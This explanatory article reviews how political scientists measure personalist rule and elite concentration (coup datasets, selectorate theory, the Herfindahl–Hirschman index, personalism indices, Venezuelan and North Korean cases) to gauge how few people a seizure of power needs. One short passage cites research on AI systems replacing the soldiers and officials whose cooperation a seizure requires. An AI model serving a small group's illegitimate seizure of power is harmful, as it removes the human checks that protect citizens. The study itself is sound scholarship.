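# Measuring Personal Rule and Elite Concentration to Assess How Easily a Small Group Could Seize Power

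## Seizing power and the number of people it takes

To seize power is to take or keep control of a state by illegitimate means. Examples include soldiers overthrowing a president and a president taking over the powers of parliament and the courts. One person can rarely do this alone. Others have to move the troops, sign the orders, pay the salaries and read the announcement on television, and many more people have to let it happen.

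The number of people needed to seize power depends partly on how concentrated control of a country already is. If one leader already appoints every general, or one family owns most of the television stations, a plot may need fewer recruits. To measure this concentration, political scientists and economists score how personal a leader's rule is, estimate how much wealth the richest people hold, identify who owns the news media and, more recently, trace who controls the leading AI firms and their computing power. Many of these measures were developed for other purposes, such as merger control, so using them as evidence about seizures of power takes some care.

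### Coups and incumbent takeovers

A coup is an attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting leader unlawfully. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged fourteen earlier datasets and removed about 800 entries, including rebellions, protests, rumours and events they could not verify. They count an event as a coup attempt only if it targets the chief executive, the plotters belong to the state apparatus, and the attempt is illegal and made openly. It does not have to cause any deaths. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore count as having failed. The online version of the dataset, Powell and Thyne (2026), lists an attempt as recent as 29 August 2026, in Niger.

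In an incumbent takeover, a sitting leader unlawfully or illegitimately removes limits on his or her own power. Coup datasets usually leave these events out because nobody is trying to unseat the leader. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, collected them separately and found 495 by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Some leaders closed parliaments and others evaded term limits. A takeover can take years, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. Political scientists call the sudden, illegal form a self-coup, and Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 that took place between 1950 and 2022.

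A sudden attempt to seize power failed in South Korea after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on late-night television on 3 December 2024. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that martial law lasted only hours. Armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree, and the cabinet had to lift it. By July 2026 Yoon had received a life sentence for rebellion, which he was appealing.

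The trials that followed showed unusually clearly whose help Yoon needed. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), a Seoul court gave five former commanders between nine and eighteen years for sending troops to the Assembly and the election commission and for organising teams to arrest politicians. Yoon mostly bypassed the cabinet. Kim recounts that several of the people he summoned that night testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, and he left nine other ministers out or told them too late. With a handful of senior officers and little input from the cabinet, Yoon could start imposing martial law, but he could not keep a few hundred determined legislators out of the Assembly building.

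Coups also depend on the cooperation of many people. Powell and Thyne point out that civilians in government often begin a coup by themselves, and that the armed forces decide later whether it will work. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia could not win support across the military, and his attempt collapsed. Yet a few battalions have sometimes been enough where they could stop other forces from intervening, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought. A seizure of power therefore needs some people to act and many more to stand aside, and in some countries it can be easy to find the people to act but hard to get the rest to stand aside. Cooperation is still needed after the seizure, because even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce to get anything done.

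### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory formally models how many supporters a leader needs and how that number affects the leader's behaviour. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest set of those people whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. Teaching slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give examples. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizenry and the winning coalition is a majority or plurality of voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate is the party's members and the winning coalition is its central committee. In a junta, the selectorate is the officer corps and the winning coalition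 is some critical group of generals and colonels.

A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts, monopolies and bribes, or with public goods that benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the choice with a leader who has $1,000 to spend. Spending it all on a public good would give every person in the country a benefit worth $20. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same $20 to each. A leader who needs only a small coalition can therefore stay in office by rewarding its members and neglecting everyone else.

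The second half of the theory concerns loyalty. A challenger must draw enough people away from the leader's coalition to break it while assembling a winning coalition of his own. But his promises to potential defectors are not very credible, because once in office he can choose his supporters afresh and may leave them out. In the model, a defector's chance of a place is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition is 10 people drawn from a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is one in a hundred; if the selectorate is 20, it is one in two. The smaller the ratio, the riskier it is to defect, and the less the leader has to give supporters to keep them loyal.

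In selectorate theory, a small winning coalition makes an incumbent takeover easier because fewer people have to go along with it. But if the selectorate is large, coalition members also have strong reasons to stay loyal, which makes it harder to recruit them for a coup. The theory also includes a motive for incumbent takeovers. Speaking at Harvard in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that leaders would always prefer a smaller winning coalition, although the threat of an uprising can persuade them to enlarge it. He also said that coups and revolutions occur below a certain threshold of coalition size.

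In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticized the statistical methods used in some of the theory's main tests. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of how those tests handled control variables, but rejected the claim that coalition size fails to predict public and private goods. Even if coalition size does predict what governments provide, that would not show that W predicts who can seize power, because W describes the support a leader needs under the existing institutions, and a seizure is an attempt to get around them.

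A further simplification, which matters more for measurement, is that the model gives every member of the selectorate equal weight. In practice, the commander of the capital's garrison counts for more than a provincial party secretary. Accounting for such differences requires knowing how unevenly people hold the sources of power.

### Measuring concentration

Economists have the most developed tools for this, because competition authorities need to know when a few firms dominate a market. The commonest is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. Take each owner's percentage share, square it, and add up the squares:

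HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three owners hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the sum of their squared shares is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single owner with everything scores 10,000, and many tiny owners score close to zero. Some writers use fractions instead of percentages, so Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, gives the same example as 0.38. When American authorities screen mergers, they treat a market that scores between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), but these thresholds have no political meaning.

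Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of owners, which is the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score. This number is easier to picture than the HHI. The three unequal owners have an HHI of 3,800, so their ownership is about as concentrated as that of 2.6 equal owners.

Top-share ratios are cruder than either. They add up the shares of the largest owners, usually the largest one or four. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that these ratios do not show how the leading firms divide their share among themselves, or how the rest divide theirs. The table below compares three distributions, and its last column gives the smallest number of owners who together hold more than half.

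| Shares (per cent) | HHI | Effective number | Largest owner | Largest four | Fewest owners with over half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 | 2.6 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 2,600 | 3.8 | 30 | 100 | 2 |
| 51, and forty-nine owners with 1 each | 2,650 | 3.8 | 51 | 54 | 1 |

The four-owner ratio does not distinguish the first distribution from the second, and the effective number does not distinguish the second from the third, even though one person in the third can outvote everyone else. An index that averages over the whole market can be badly misleading about how many people would have to agree, and the largest owner's share may be more useful for that purpose.

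Kvålseth makes a different criticism, that equal changes in the HHI do not represent equal changes in concentration. Moving five percentage points from the smallest of four firms to the largest raises the index much more when their shares are 70, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, where the index is already high, than when they are 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent. This matters when comparing a rise in one country with a rise in another.

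All of these figures also depend on whose share one counts. Owning part of a company normally brings a claim on its profits (cash-flow rights) and votes over what it does (control rights). *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1998) traced the ultimate owners of large companies in 27 wealthy economies and found that controlling shareholders typically had far more power over a company than their cash-flow rights would suggest. Some held shares with extra votes, but more often they used pyramids, in which one company controls a second, which controls a third.

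La Porta and colleagues give a Canadian example that combines unequal voting rights with a chain of companies. Peter Munk held 79.7 per cent of the votes in a company called Horsham with only 7.3 per cent of its capital, and Horsham held 16.3 per cent of Barrick Gold, the mining company that Munk had founded and ran. His claim on Barrick through Horsham was therefore about 1.2 per cent (7.3 per cent of 16.3 per cent). Because La Porta and colleagues used 20 per cent of the votes as their test of control, they classed Barrick as having no controlling owner, even though they say Munk evidently controlled it.

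Technology firms have taken the separation further. According to *Pre-declaration* (2026), a statement from the British pension investor Railpen, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta but about 13 per cent of the economic interest. Anthropic's plans for its stock-market listing include a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold that share, while a separate trust picks most of the board. An HHI calculated from claims on Anthropic's profits would omit the share, and one calculated from votes would treat it as having a single owner, although most of the founders must agree before they can use it as they choose.

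### The smallest sufficient group

The ideal measure would be the size of the smallest sufficient group, meaning the fewest people who together control enough of every resource that a given seizure of power requires. These resources might be troops near the capital, the signatures that make an order look lawful, money and airtime. A self-coup and a barracks revolt need different mixtures of these, so a country has several such numbers.

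The idea comes from weighted voting, in which some voters have more votes than others, as in a shareholders' meeting. Each voter has a weight, the rules set a quota, and any set of voters whose combined weight reaches the quota is a winning coalition. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and a quota of more than half, the largest shareholder cannot win alone, but the other two cannot win without him. If the quota is 90 per cent, all three must agree. Selectorate theory's W is the special case in which every weight is the same.

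Seizing power is like having to win several weighted votes at once, one for each resource the plotters need. One person may have a say in more than one vote, as when a president who commands the army also owns a television network. Such overlap can shrink the group needed even if no single resource has become more concentrated. Conversely, the group may still have to include dozens of people in a country where one man owns the media, because a coup there requires dozens of colonels.

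The analogy with shareholder voting is imperfect because soldiers may disobey a general's orders, whereas a shareholder directly controls the votes he casts. The smallest sufficient group is therefore best read as a minimum, which assumes that subordinates follow their chiefs and that nobody else resists. Yoon's commanders did what he asked, for example, but the blockade still did not hold. The measure also leaves open whether the people in the group would want to join.

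A rise in a measure of personal rule or elite concentration matters here only to the extent that it shows fewer people must agree to a seizure of power. For example, if the richest hundred families doubled their share of a country's wealth, a seizure would become easier only if their money could buy something that plotters would otherwise have to get from a larger number of people.

Advanced AI has revived the question of how many people it takes to seize power. Forethought warns that AI systems could one day replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a leader now needs. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, extends this concern to the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who make up a ruling coalition.

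## The Geddes–Wright–Frantz index of personal rule in dictatorships

Two dictators can depend on equally small winning coalitions and have very different amounts of personal power. A dictator who answers to a dozen generals who chose him and could remove him has less power than one who picked his dozen generals himself. A widely used index of personal rule is meant to measure this difference. The political scientist Barbara Geddes laid the groundwork for it in 1999 and later worked with Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz to score each year of a dictator's rule.

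### From fixed types to a yearly score

Geddes began by sorting dictatorships into three types: those ruled by a dominant party, those ruled by the military as an institution, and those she called personalist, where neither a strong party nor a unified military constrains the dictator. She wanted to test whether some types break down more easily than others, so she left out democracies, monarchies, periods of anarchy and any dictatorship that lasted less than three years.

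Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, extended this work to 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine the group from which leaders can come and who influences policy and the choice of leader. One regime can therefore outlast several rulers. When Hosni Mubarak succeeded the assassinated Anwar Sadat in Egypt, the same group stayed in control, so the regime continued. But if officers from one ethnic group overthrow officers from another, a new regime begins, even though soldiers rule before and after. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime.

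In the 2014 article, Geddes and colleagues also distinguish their approach from selectorate theory. They agree that the people whose support a dictator needs are central, but they care more about whose interests those people represent and whether they can restrain him than about how many there are. A military regime and a personalist dictatorship might have the same formal institutions and the same ratio of winning coalition to selectorate, even though the officers around the leader can restrain him in the first and mostly cannot in the second.

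The types missed changes within a regime because each regime kept the same type for as long as it lasted. Communist China counted as a party regime both when Mao Zedong dominated the party and when his successors shared power. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda recount the political scientist Milan Svolik's 2012 objection that the categories overlapped and did not cover every case. He also thought it very hard to say objectively when a military or party dictatorship had turned into a personalist one, because each type measured a different aspect of politics. For example, a dictatorship can have a ruling party that does whatever one man wants.

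Other researchers tried to replace the types with a sliding scale. Some used the formal limits on a leader's authority, which rarely change much from year to year. Others used the leader's time in office, which is circular because gathering power helps a leader stay. Jessica Weeks took the yes-or-no questions behind Geddes's original types and calculated the share answered yes, but her scores barely changed during a ruler's tenure.

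For *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz collected new historical data on what dictators did and when. They treat every dictatorship as personalist to some degree, and that degree can change while the same person rules. It depends on how much personal discretion the dictator has over the main levers of power, and whether the military high command or the party's executive committee can still block him.

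### The eight indicators

The index is based on eight questions about the leader's relations with the armed forces, the ruling party and senior officials. The table follows Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's descriptions of these questions.

| Indicator | Coders answer yes if |
|---|---|
| Security services | the leader personally controls the security apparatus |
| Loyalist armed units | the leader creates a paramilitary force, a presidential guard or a new security force loyal to himself |
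| Military promotions | the leader promotes officers who are loyal to him or come from his support group, or forces officers from other groups to retire |
| Purges of officers | the leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |
| High office | access to office depends on personal loyalty to the leader |
| Party appointments | the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee |
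| Party decisions | the party's executive committee is a rubber stamp for the leader, or does not exist |
| New party | the leader creates a new support party after seizing power |

*The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (Song and Wright, 2018) lists nearly the same questions in slightly more detail. Its question on promotions mentions officers from the leader's ethnic, tribal or regional group, and its question on high office also covers whether he appoints relatives.

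They also describe a coding rule that greatly affects the results. Once something has happened under a leader, coders keep the answer at yes for as long as he stays in power. If a dictator jails rival officers in his second year, he still gets a yes for purges in his thirtieth. This makes some sense, because the surviving officers will remember, but it means that scores mostly climb during a ruler's tenure, even if he later becomes weaker. The rule may have exceptions, since Song and Wright's chart of China shows the party reasserting itself in the early 1970s, while Mao was still alive.

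All eight questions bear on how many people could refuse to go along with an incumbent takeover. A general who owes his post to the leader is less likely to refuse an order than one who rose through an independent army. If a presidential guard exists, the regular army's refusal may matter less. But the questions do not measure how many people could still refuse, so researchers cannot use the index to calculate the size of the smallest group that could carry out a takeover.

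### How the model turns eight answers into a score

Some yes answers are much better evidence of personal power than others, so a simple count would give too much weight to the weaker ones. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that dictators whose first step on the civilian side was to create a party averaged 0.31 on the finished index over their time in power, while those who began by handing out offices for loyalty averaged 0.51. Many of those who began with a party were military rulers who wanted a civilian support organisation, like Park Chung-hee in South Korea after his takeover in 1961.

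An item-response model estimates from the data how much each answer should count. Psychologists developed such models to estimate a student's hidden ability from exam answers. Here the hidden quantity is personalism, written θ, and the eight questions are the exam. The input is a table with a row for each year of each dictatorship and a column for each question. The index builds on the 2014 dataset, which has 4,587 country-years.

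The model assumes that the probability of a yes rises with θ along an S-shaped curve:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The location, b, is the level of personalism at which a yes and a no are equally likely. It is low for steps that most dictators take and high for steps that only very dominant ones take. The weight, a, determines how steeply the probability of a yes rises around that point. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021), in *Personalism in Democracies*, use the same kind of equation but call the location difficulty and the weight discrimination. An item with high discrimination clearly separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones.

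Suppose two invented items both have a location of 1, but one has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 0.5. For a ruler at θ = 0, the probability of a yes is 12 per cent on the heavier item and 38 per cent on the lighter one. For a ruler at θ = 2, the probabilities are 88 and 62 per cent. The more dominant ruler is therefore about 7.4 times as likely to get a yes on the heavier item, but only about 1.6 times as likely to get one on the lighter item. If both answers are yes, the model multiplies these ratios to get about 12. It can multiply them because it assumes that, among rulers with the same θ, knowing the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another.

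The software estimates the weights, the locations and the values of θ from the pattern of answers. An item gets a large weight if yeses on it tend to accompany yeses on the other items, and a weight near zero if its answers seem unrelated to theirs. Each ruler then receives a score from 0 to 1 for each year, and the average is about 0.37. The scale has no natural unit, so a ruler at 0.6 does not have twice the power of a ruler at 0.3.

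When all eight answers are known, the model ranks rulers only by the sum of the weights of the items answered yes. The items' locations affect how far apart the scores are, but not their order. A dictator who has subdued the army and left the party alone can therefore get the same score as one who has done the reverse. These situations would be very different for someone planning an incumbent takeover, because the first dictator still has to worry about a politburo and the second about his generals.

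The answers to the eight individual items may be more useful than the total score for assessing how easily a small group could seize power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda split the items into a military half and a civilian half, and found that new dictators tend to concentrate on the military. Scores on both halves then rise together for about twenty years on average. The longest-serving rulers have very high levels of control over the military, but less control on the civilian side.

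### Kim Il-sung's rise

A score can rise under one ruler, as it did under Kim Il-sung, who led North Korea from its founding in 1948 until his death in 1994. Song and Wright traced his consolidation of power item by item. They used a ten-item version of the index, which adds questions about how the leader was selected and whether he rules by plebiscite, and they combined the items with principal-components analysis, a different way to compute a weighted total. Despite these differences, the dates when items common to both versions change are informative.

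Kim scored a yes on military promotions from the start because members of his own faction, former guerrillas from Manchuria, had filled most of the senior security posts before 1948. The item for purges changed to yes in December 1950, during the Korean War, when he removed Mu Chong, the leading general of a rival faction with close ties to China, along with several division-level commanders. The item for control of the security apparatus changed to yes in 1956. In 1955, Kim had purged Pak Il-u, a former interior minister, and the regime had created the Pyongyang Defense Command, a military unit outside the normal chain of command.

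Kim took longer to gain control of the party. Rival factions tried and failed to unseat him in August 1956, and he then purged them from the Politburo. In 1966 he abolished the posts of party chairman and vice-chairman and became general secretary, and in 1967 he purged a group that had been a junior partner of his faction. Song and Wright consider the party a rubber stamp by 1968. Kim was also coded yes on the high-office indicator when his younger brother became head of the party department that supervised the military and the government. He was never coded yes for creating a new party or a paramilitary force, so he finished with six of the eight indicators.

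Nobody stopped Kim from taking more power. In general, the main deterrent to a dictator doing so is the risk that the people around him will stage a coup, and they can do that only if they can act together. Kim's supporters belonged to four factions that had never had to fight side by side to win power, because the Soviet army had put the regime in place. In 1946, Soviet forces had also disarmed perhaps 2,000 Korean soldiers crossing the border from China, who might have given a rival faction its own army. During the war, Kim dismissed Mu Chong, the Korean general with the best Chinese connections, after agreeing to a joint command with the Chinese but before it took effect.

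Under the old types, North Korea looked similar to its communist neighbours, although Geddes had classed it as a hybrid of party and personalist rule. The yearly scores distinguish it from them. In Vietnam, Lê Duẩn's score jumped in 1977 after he purged pro-Chinese factions, but only to the average for dictatorships at the time. Mao's score rose well above the average during the Cultural Revolution, but the party recovered some of its power before he died and arrested his wife and her allies soon after his death. The North Korean party could not stop Kim grooming his son as his successor from as early as 1974.

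Kim promoted loyal officers first and purged others later, which was a fairly common order. In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data, 139 dictators began with loyal promotions alone as their first military step, and a purge was the most frequent second step. Only seven dictators began with a purge alone. They lasted less than four years on average, whereas those who purged as a second step lasted about sixteen. A dictator has to survive for a while to take a second step at all, so this difference doesn't show that waiting to purge kept dictators in power. The seven may have purged early because they were already in danger. If so, a yes on the index's purge item can sometimes be a sign of weakness.

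### Party dominance, military rule and personalism

The eight questions were chosen with personalism in mind, so they can't show whether it would also emerge from a wider set of facts about dictatorships. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright (2021) used dozens of features to estimate the dimensions along which regimes differ. He found three dimensions, party dominance, military rule and personalism, which correspond closely to Geddes's original types. Each regime has a position on every dimension, which can change from year to year, rather than having to belong to one type, so North Korea can have both a dominant party and a dominant leader.

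Wright also found that these dimensions are statistically almost unrelated to the usual measures of how democratic or autocratic a country is. A low democracy score is therefore little help in telling whether one man or a committee runs a dictatorship. This is an important gap in the standard democracy indices when estimating how many people a seizure of power would require, because two equally undemocratic countries can differ greatly in how many insiders could block their leader. Wright's yearly data add information that existing typologies lack for only one of the three dimensions, personalism.

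### Coverage and coding problems

The index's most obvious weakness is that its scores stop in 2010. The regime dataset they are based on stops in the same year, according to Frantz's data page, *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set*. The Quality of Government Institute in Sweden, which distributes the regime data, lists the last update of *Autocratic Regime Data* as June 2014. Frantz and colleagues used a newer list of democracies and dictatorships for their work on democracies up to 2020, but there appears to be no public extension of the eight-item scores. The index therefore does not cover Xi Jinping or Kim Jong-un, and it covers only part of Vladimir Putin's rule.

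Those missing years probably matter a lot. CNAS (2021), a Washington research organisation, used the older types and reported that personalist regimes grew from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010. It expected the trend to have continued, citing Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Nicaragua under Daniel Ortega. Anyone who wants a current score for a dictatorship would have to answer the eight questions again, and might not apply the same standards as the original coders.

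That may be difficult, because the coders had to interpret histories of secretive governments. Song and Wright treat the Pyongyang Defense Command as evidence that Kim controlled the security apparatus, but not as a new loyalist force, although another coder might have. They describe the purge of 1950 as a removal of military commanders, while Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe it as a purge of party members whom Kim accused of resisting the enemy too weakly. They also date Mao's personal control of the military to 1964, when he changed China's defence strategy, which seems a debatable sign of who controlled the army. Hindsight could make this worse, since a historian who knows that a ruler became a tyrant may find early signs of it everywhere.

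The model treats each year separately, whereas some item-response models assume that a ruler's score is probably close to the previous year's, which reduces the effect of one doubtful answer. With eight yes-or-no questions, only 256 combinations of answers are possible, and a ruler's score changes only when an answer changes. The lack of smoothing helps researchers study seizures of power, because a sudden grab appears as a sudden jump in the score. But if a coder puts the event in the wrong year, the jump will be in the wrong year too, which could badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the grab came before or after a coup attempt.

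The index also excludes democracies, so it could not have given Yoon a score before he declared martial law. The same eight questions would not work well for elected leaders. Frantz and colleagues note that these leaders seldom create personal security forces, and that most do not bargain with military officers over policy or appointments. They bargain mainly with their parties, so the separate ten-item index for democracies concentrates on the relationship between leader and party.

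## An index of personal rule for democracies

An elected leader who wants to remove the limits on his power usually has to start with his own party. Its legislators can block his bills, its ministers can refuse to carry out his plans, and its senior figures can sometimes replace him. If he already dominates the party, he has fewer people to persuade. Frantz and colleagues therefore focused their index for democracies on the party and left out the questions about officers and presidential guards that make up half of the index for dictatorships.

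They also had a statistical reason for leaving out military items. An item helps to rank leaders only if their scores differ, and most elected leaders would score the same on questions about the armed forces. In an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026), Frantz said that democratic militaries are usually more professional and that leaders' control over them varies little. She suggested that the United States might now be an exception, because President Trump's efforts to purge the military and the activities of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, partly resemble what she would expect in an autocracy. An index without military items cannot measure such a change.

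### The ten items

Eight of the ten items concern the leader's history before taking office, mostly with the party that first backed him or her for chief executive. Frantz and colleagues collected these facts themselves. The other two are ratings by country experts from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), a large academic effort to measure political institutions, and from its companion dataset on parties.

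| Item | Counts towards personal rule if | Weight (β) | Location (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party experience | the leader had not spent more than ten years in the party, or it was under 44 years old | 2.52 | −0.70 |
| Party creation | the leader created the party | 2.46 | 0.69 |
| Local appointed office | the leader had never held one with the party | 1.63 | −2.48 |
| National appointed office | the leader had never held one with the party, such as a cabinet post | 1.29 | −0.22 |
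| National elected office | the leader had never held one with the party | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Party personalism (expert rating) | the party serves the will and priorities of one leader | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Local elected office | the leader had never held one with the party, such as mayor | 0.74 | −2.12 |
| Leader's image (expert rating) | the government presents the leader as an extraordinary person | 0.63 | 1.47 |
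| National party post | the leader had never held one, such as treasurer | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Independent | the leader had held office as an independent | 0.54 | 3.92 |

Frantz and colleagues word six of these items as experience a leader has. Because the model gives all ten items positive weights, the table reverses those six so that a lack of experience counts towards personal rule. Their commentary does not always fit this reading. For example, they write that leaders who held a national party post are more likely to score high, which would be odd for an index of how little a leader owes to a party.

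The threshold for party experience is demanding. Viktor Orbán had belonged to Fidesz for more than twenty years when he returned as Hungary's prime minister in 2010, but this did not count because the party, which he founded as a movement in 1988, was too young. A party founded in 1989, as communism collapsed in eastern Europe, will not reach the required age of 44 until 2033. The rule therefore tends to raise scores in young democracies, although Frantz and colleagues say that their concept of personalism does not include a democracy's age. Some of the difference between young and old democracies is probably real. *Collegial versus personal political parties* (2024) compares three other measures of how far leaders dominate parties, one based on the parties' written rules, and all three indicate that older democracies have less personal parties.

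### Facts from before the election

Expert judgements about a sitting leader are hard to use for prediction, because the experts have seen what the leader has done. Frantz gave the example of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. The more he damaged democracy, the more likely experts were to rate him a populist. Using those ratings to show that populists damage democracy would be partly circular.

Using facts from before the election avoids this problem. Hugo Chávez's actions as president of Venezuela could not change whether he had created his own party in the 1990s. The eight biographical items are also available on the day a leader takes office, before any attempt to weaken the courts or postpone an election. This makes the index a leading indicator, a measure that can change before the outcome it is meant to predict.

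However, a high score before a democracy declines does not show that personal rule caused the decline. Voters may turn to outsiders because their democracy is already in trouble. *Surfing Waves or Making Waves* (Li, Pang and Tai, 2025) reports preliminary results that countries with less public trust in elections were more likely to elect personalist leaders, but that those leaders did not appear to reduce trust further once in office. A high score could still be a useful warning in such a country, even if electing somebody else would not have removed the danger.

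Because the eight items use only facts from before a leader takes office, they cannot change during the leader's tenure. They may also miss important changes made before the leader takes office. Between losing office in 2002 and regaining it in 2010, Orbán rewrote Fidesz's constitution to give himself control over the choice of local party leaders, all parliamentary candidates and the head of the parliamentary group, according to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023). None of the eight items covers such rules.

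Frantz and colleagues added the two expert ratings so that scores could change over time. Experts rate the party at each election and the leader's public image every year. The second rating brings back some of the circularity, since experts judging that image may be responding to propaganda or censorship. Frantz and colleagues warn users about this and suggest that some may want to leave that rating out. The same overlap might partly explain their finding that personalism tended to rise in the year after governments censored, monitored or shut down more of the internet.

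### From ten answers to a score

An item-response model like the one for dictatorships turns the answers into a yearly score, θ. The eight biographical items follow the same S-shaped curve, while the expected value of the two ratings rises with θ in a straight line. Scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1, and range from roughly −2.5 to 3.

The published equation seems to contain a slip. Frantz and colleagues write the expression inside the curve as δ + βθ, where β is an item's weight and δ is its difficulty, which they treat as a location on the scale. But in that expression a higher δ makes a yes more common at every level of θ, whereas a yes should be rarer for an item located higher on the scale. They appear to have intended β(θ − δ), which matches the expression in the equation for dictatorships when β stands for the weight and δ for the location.

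The paper's data can be used to check whether β(θ − δ) or δ + βθ fits better. Leaders with long party experience account for 29 per cent of all years in the sample, and for 40 per cent of the years under leaders who did not create their party. If no founder has that experience, non-founders must account for 29/40 of all years, or about 73 per cent, which leaves about 27 per cent for founders. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, β(θ − δ) implies that founders are in power in about 28 per cent of years, while δ + βθ implies about 59 per cent. The first is much closer to 27 per cent, so the calculations below use it.

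Chávez has an average score of 2.55 and Carlos Andrés Pérez, an earlier Venezuelan president, has −1.34. With a weight of 2.46 and a location of 0.69, the model's probability that each had created his party is:

Chávez: β(θ − δ) = 2.46 × (2.55 − 0.69) = 4.58, so P = 99 per cent

Pérez: β(θ − δ) = 2.46 × (−1.34 − 0.69) = −4.99, so P = 0.7 per cent

The printed form would give 99.9 and 6.9 per cent. Either way, the item separates the two men sharply. Each extra point of θ multiplies the odds of having created a party by about 12, but the odds of having held office as an independent by only 1.7. Party creation and party experience are therefore the most informative biographical items.

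However, these two items partly measure the same thing. A leader who has just created the party that backs him cannot have long experience in it, and has had little chance to become a minister or mayor while a member. This overlap violates the model's assumption that answers are unrelated among leaders with the same θ. It probably makes both weights larger, and may make the gap between founders and other leaders look wider than it is.

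### Reliability

Frantz and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on which leaders or items go into the model. They split the sample in two in eight different ways, such as presidential versus parliamentary systems, years before 2006 versus later years, and new versus old democracies. For each split, they estimated the model separately for each group and compared the results with the original scores. Every correlation was 0.95 or higher. They also dropped each item in turn, and every correlation with the full index was above 0.95.

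The index is therefore stable, and a researcher would lose very little by not knowing whether a leader had ever been a party treasurer. But the items overlap so much that dropping one may not be a severe test. If the party creation item is dropped, a lack of party experience and offices still identifies most founders. Correlations also don't measure differences in level. If the 44-year rule raised every score in new democracies by half a point, the leaders of those countries would still rank in the same order relative to one another, and the split between new and old democracies would still produce a high correlation.

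### Four Venezuelan presidents

Frantz and colleagues checked the scores against political history by comparing the four presidents who governed Venezuela between 1989 and 2005, when, in the researchers' view, it became a dictatorship. The last column below shows the result of applying the equation for party creation to each president's score.

| President | Score (θ) | Created his party | Party personalism | Leader's image | Model's probability of having created a party |
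|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Andrés Pérez (1989–93) | −1.34 | No | −1.2 | −2.1 | 0.7% |
| Ramón José Velásquez (1993–94) | −1.02 | No | −1.3 | −1.6 | 1.5% |
| Rafael Caldera (1994–99) | 1.30 | Yes | 2.1 | −1.7 | 82% |
| Hugo Chávez (1999–2005) | 2.55 | Yes | 3.3 | 3.1 | 99% |

Pérez and Velásquez both came from Democratic Action, one of the country's two established parties. Pérez lost office in a corruption scandal, and Congress then appointed Velásquez, who had held several positions with the party's backing. (Octavio Lepage governed briefly between them, but he has no score because the data include only leaders in office at the start of a calendar year.)

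Caldera is a more surprising case. He had co-founded COPEI, the other established party, and had been president from 1969 to 1974. After falling out with COPEI, he created a new party, National Convergence, solely to support his 1993 candidacy. His decades in COPEI did not lower his score, because the index is based on the leader's history with the party that put him in power. He served his term and did not run in 1998, and Frantz and colleagues still class the country as a democracy at the time he left office.

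Chávez started a movement in 1982 that became his party in 1997, after he declared his candidacy. By 2005 he and his supporters dominated every branch of government.

The ranking fits what happened, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the index can give advance warning. Caldera and Chávez have the same answers on the two most heavily weighted items, since both created their parties and neither had long experience in them. Their largest recorded difference is in the rating of the leader's image, which experts based on how each government presented its president in office. In 1999, someone who knew only that Chávez had created his party would have had much the same warning about him as about Caldera.

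### Founding a party as a warning sign

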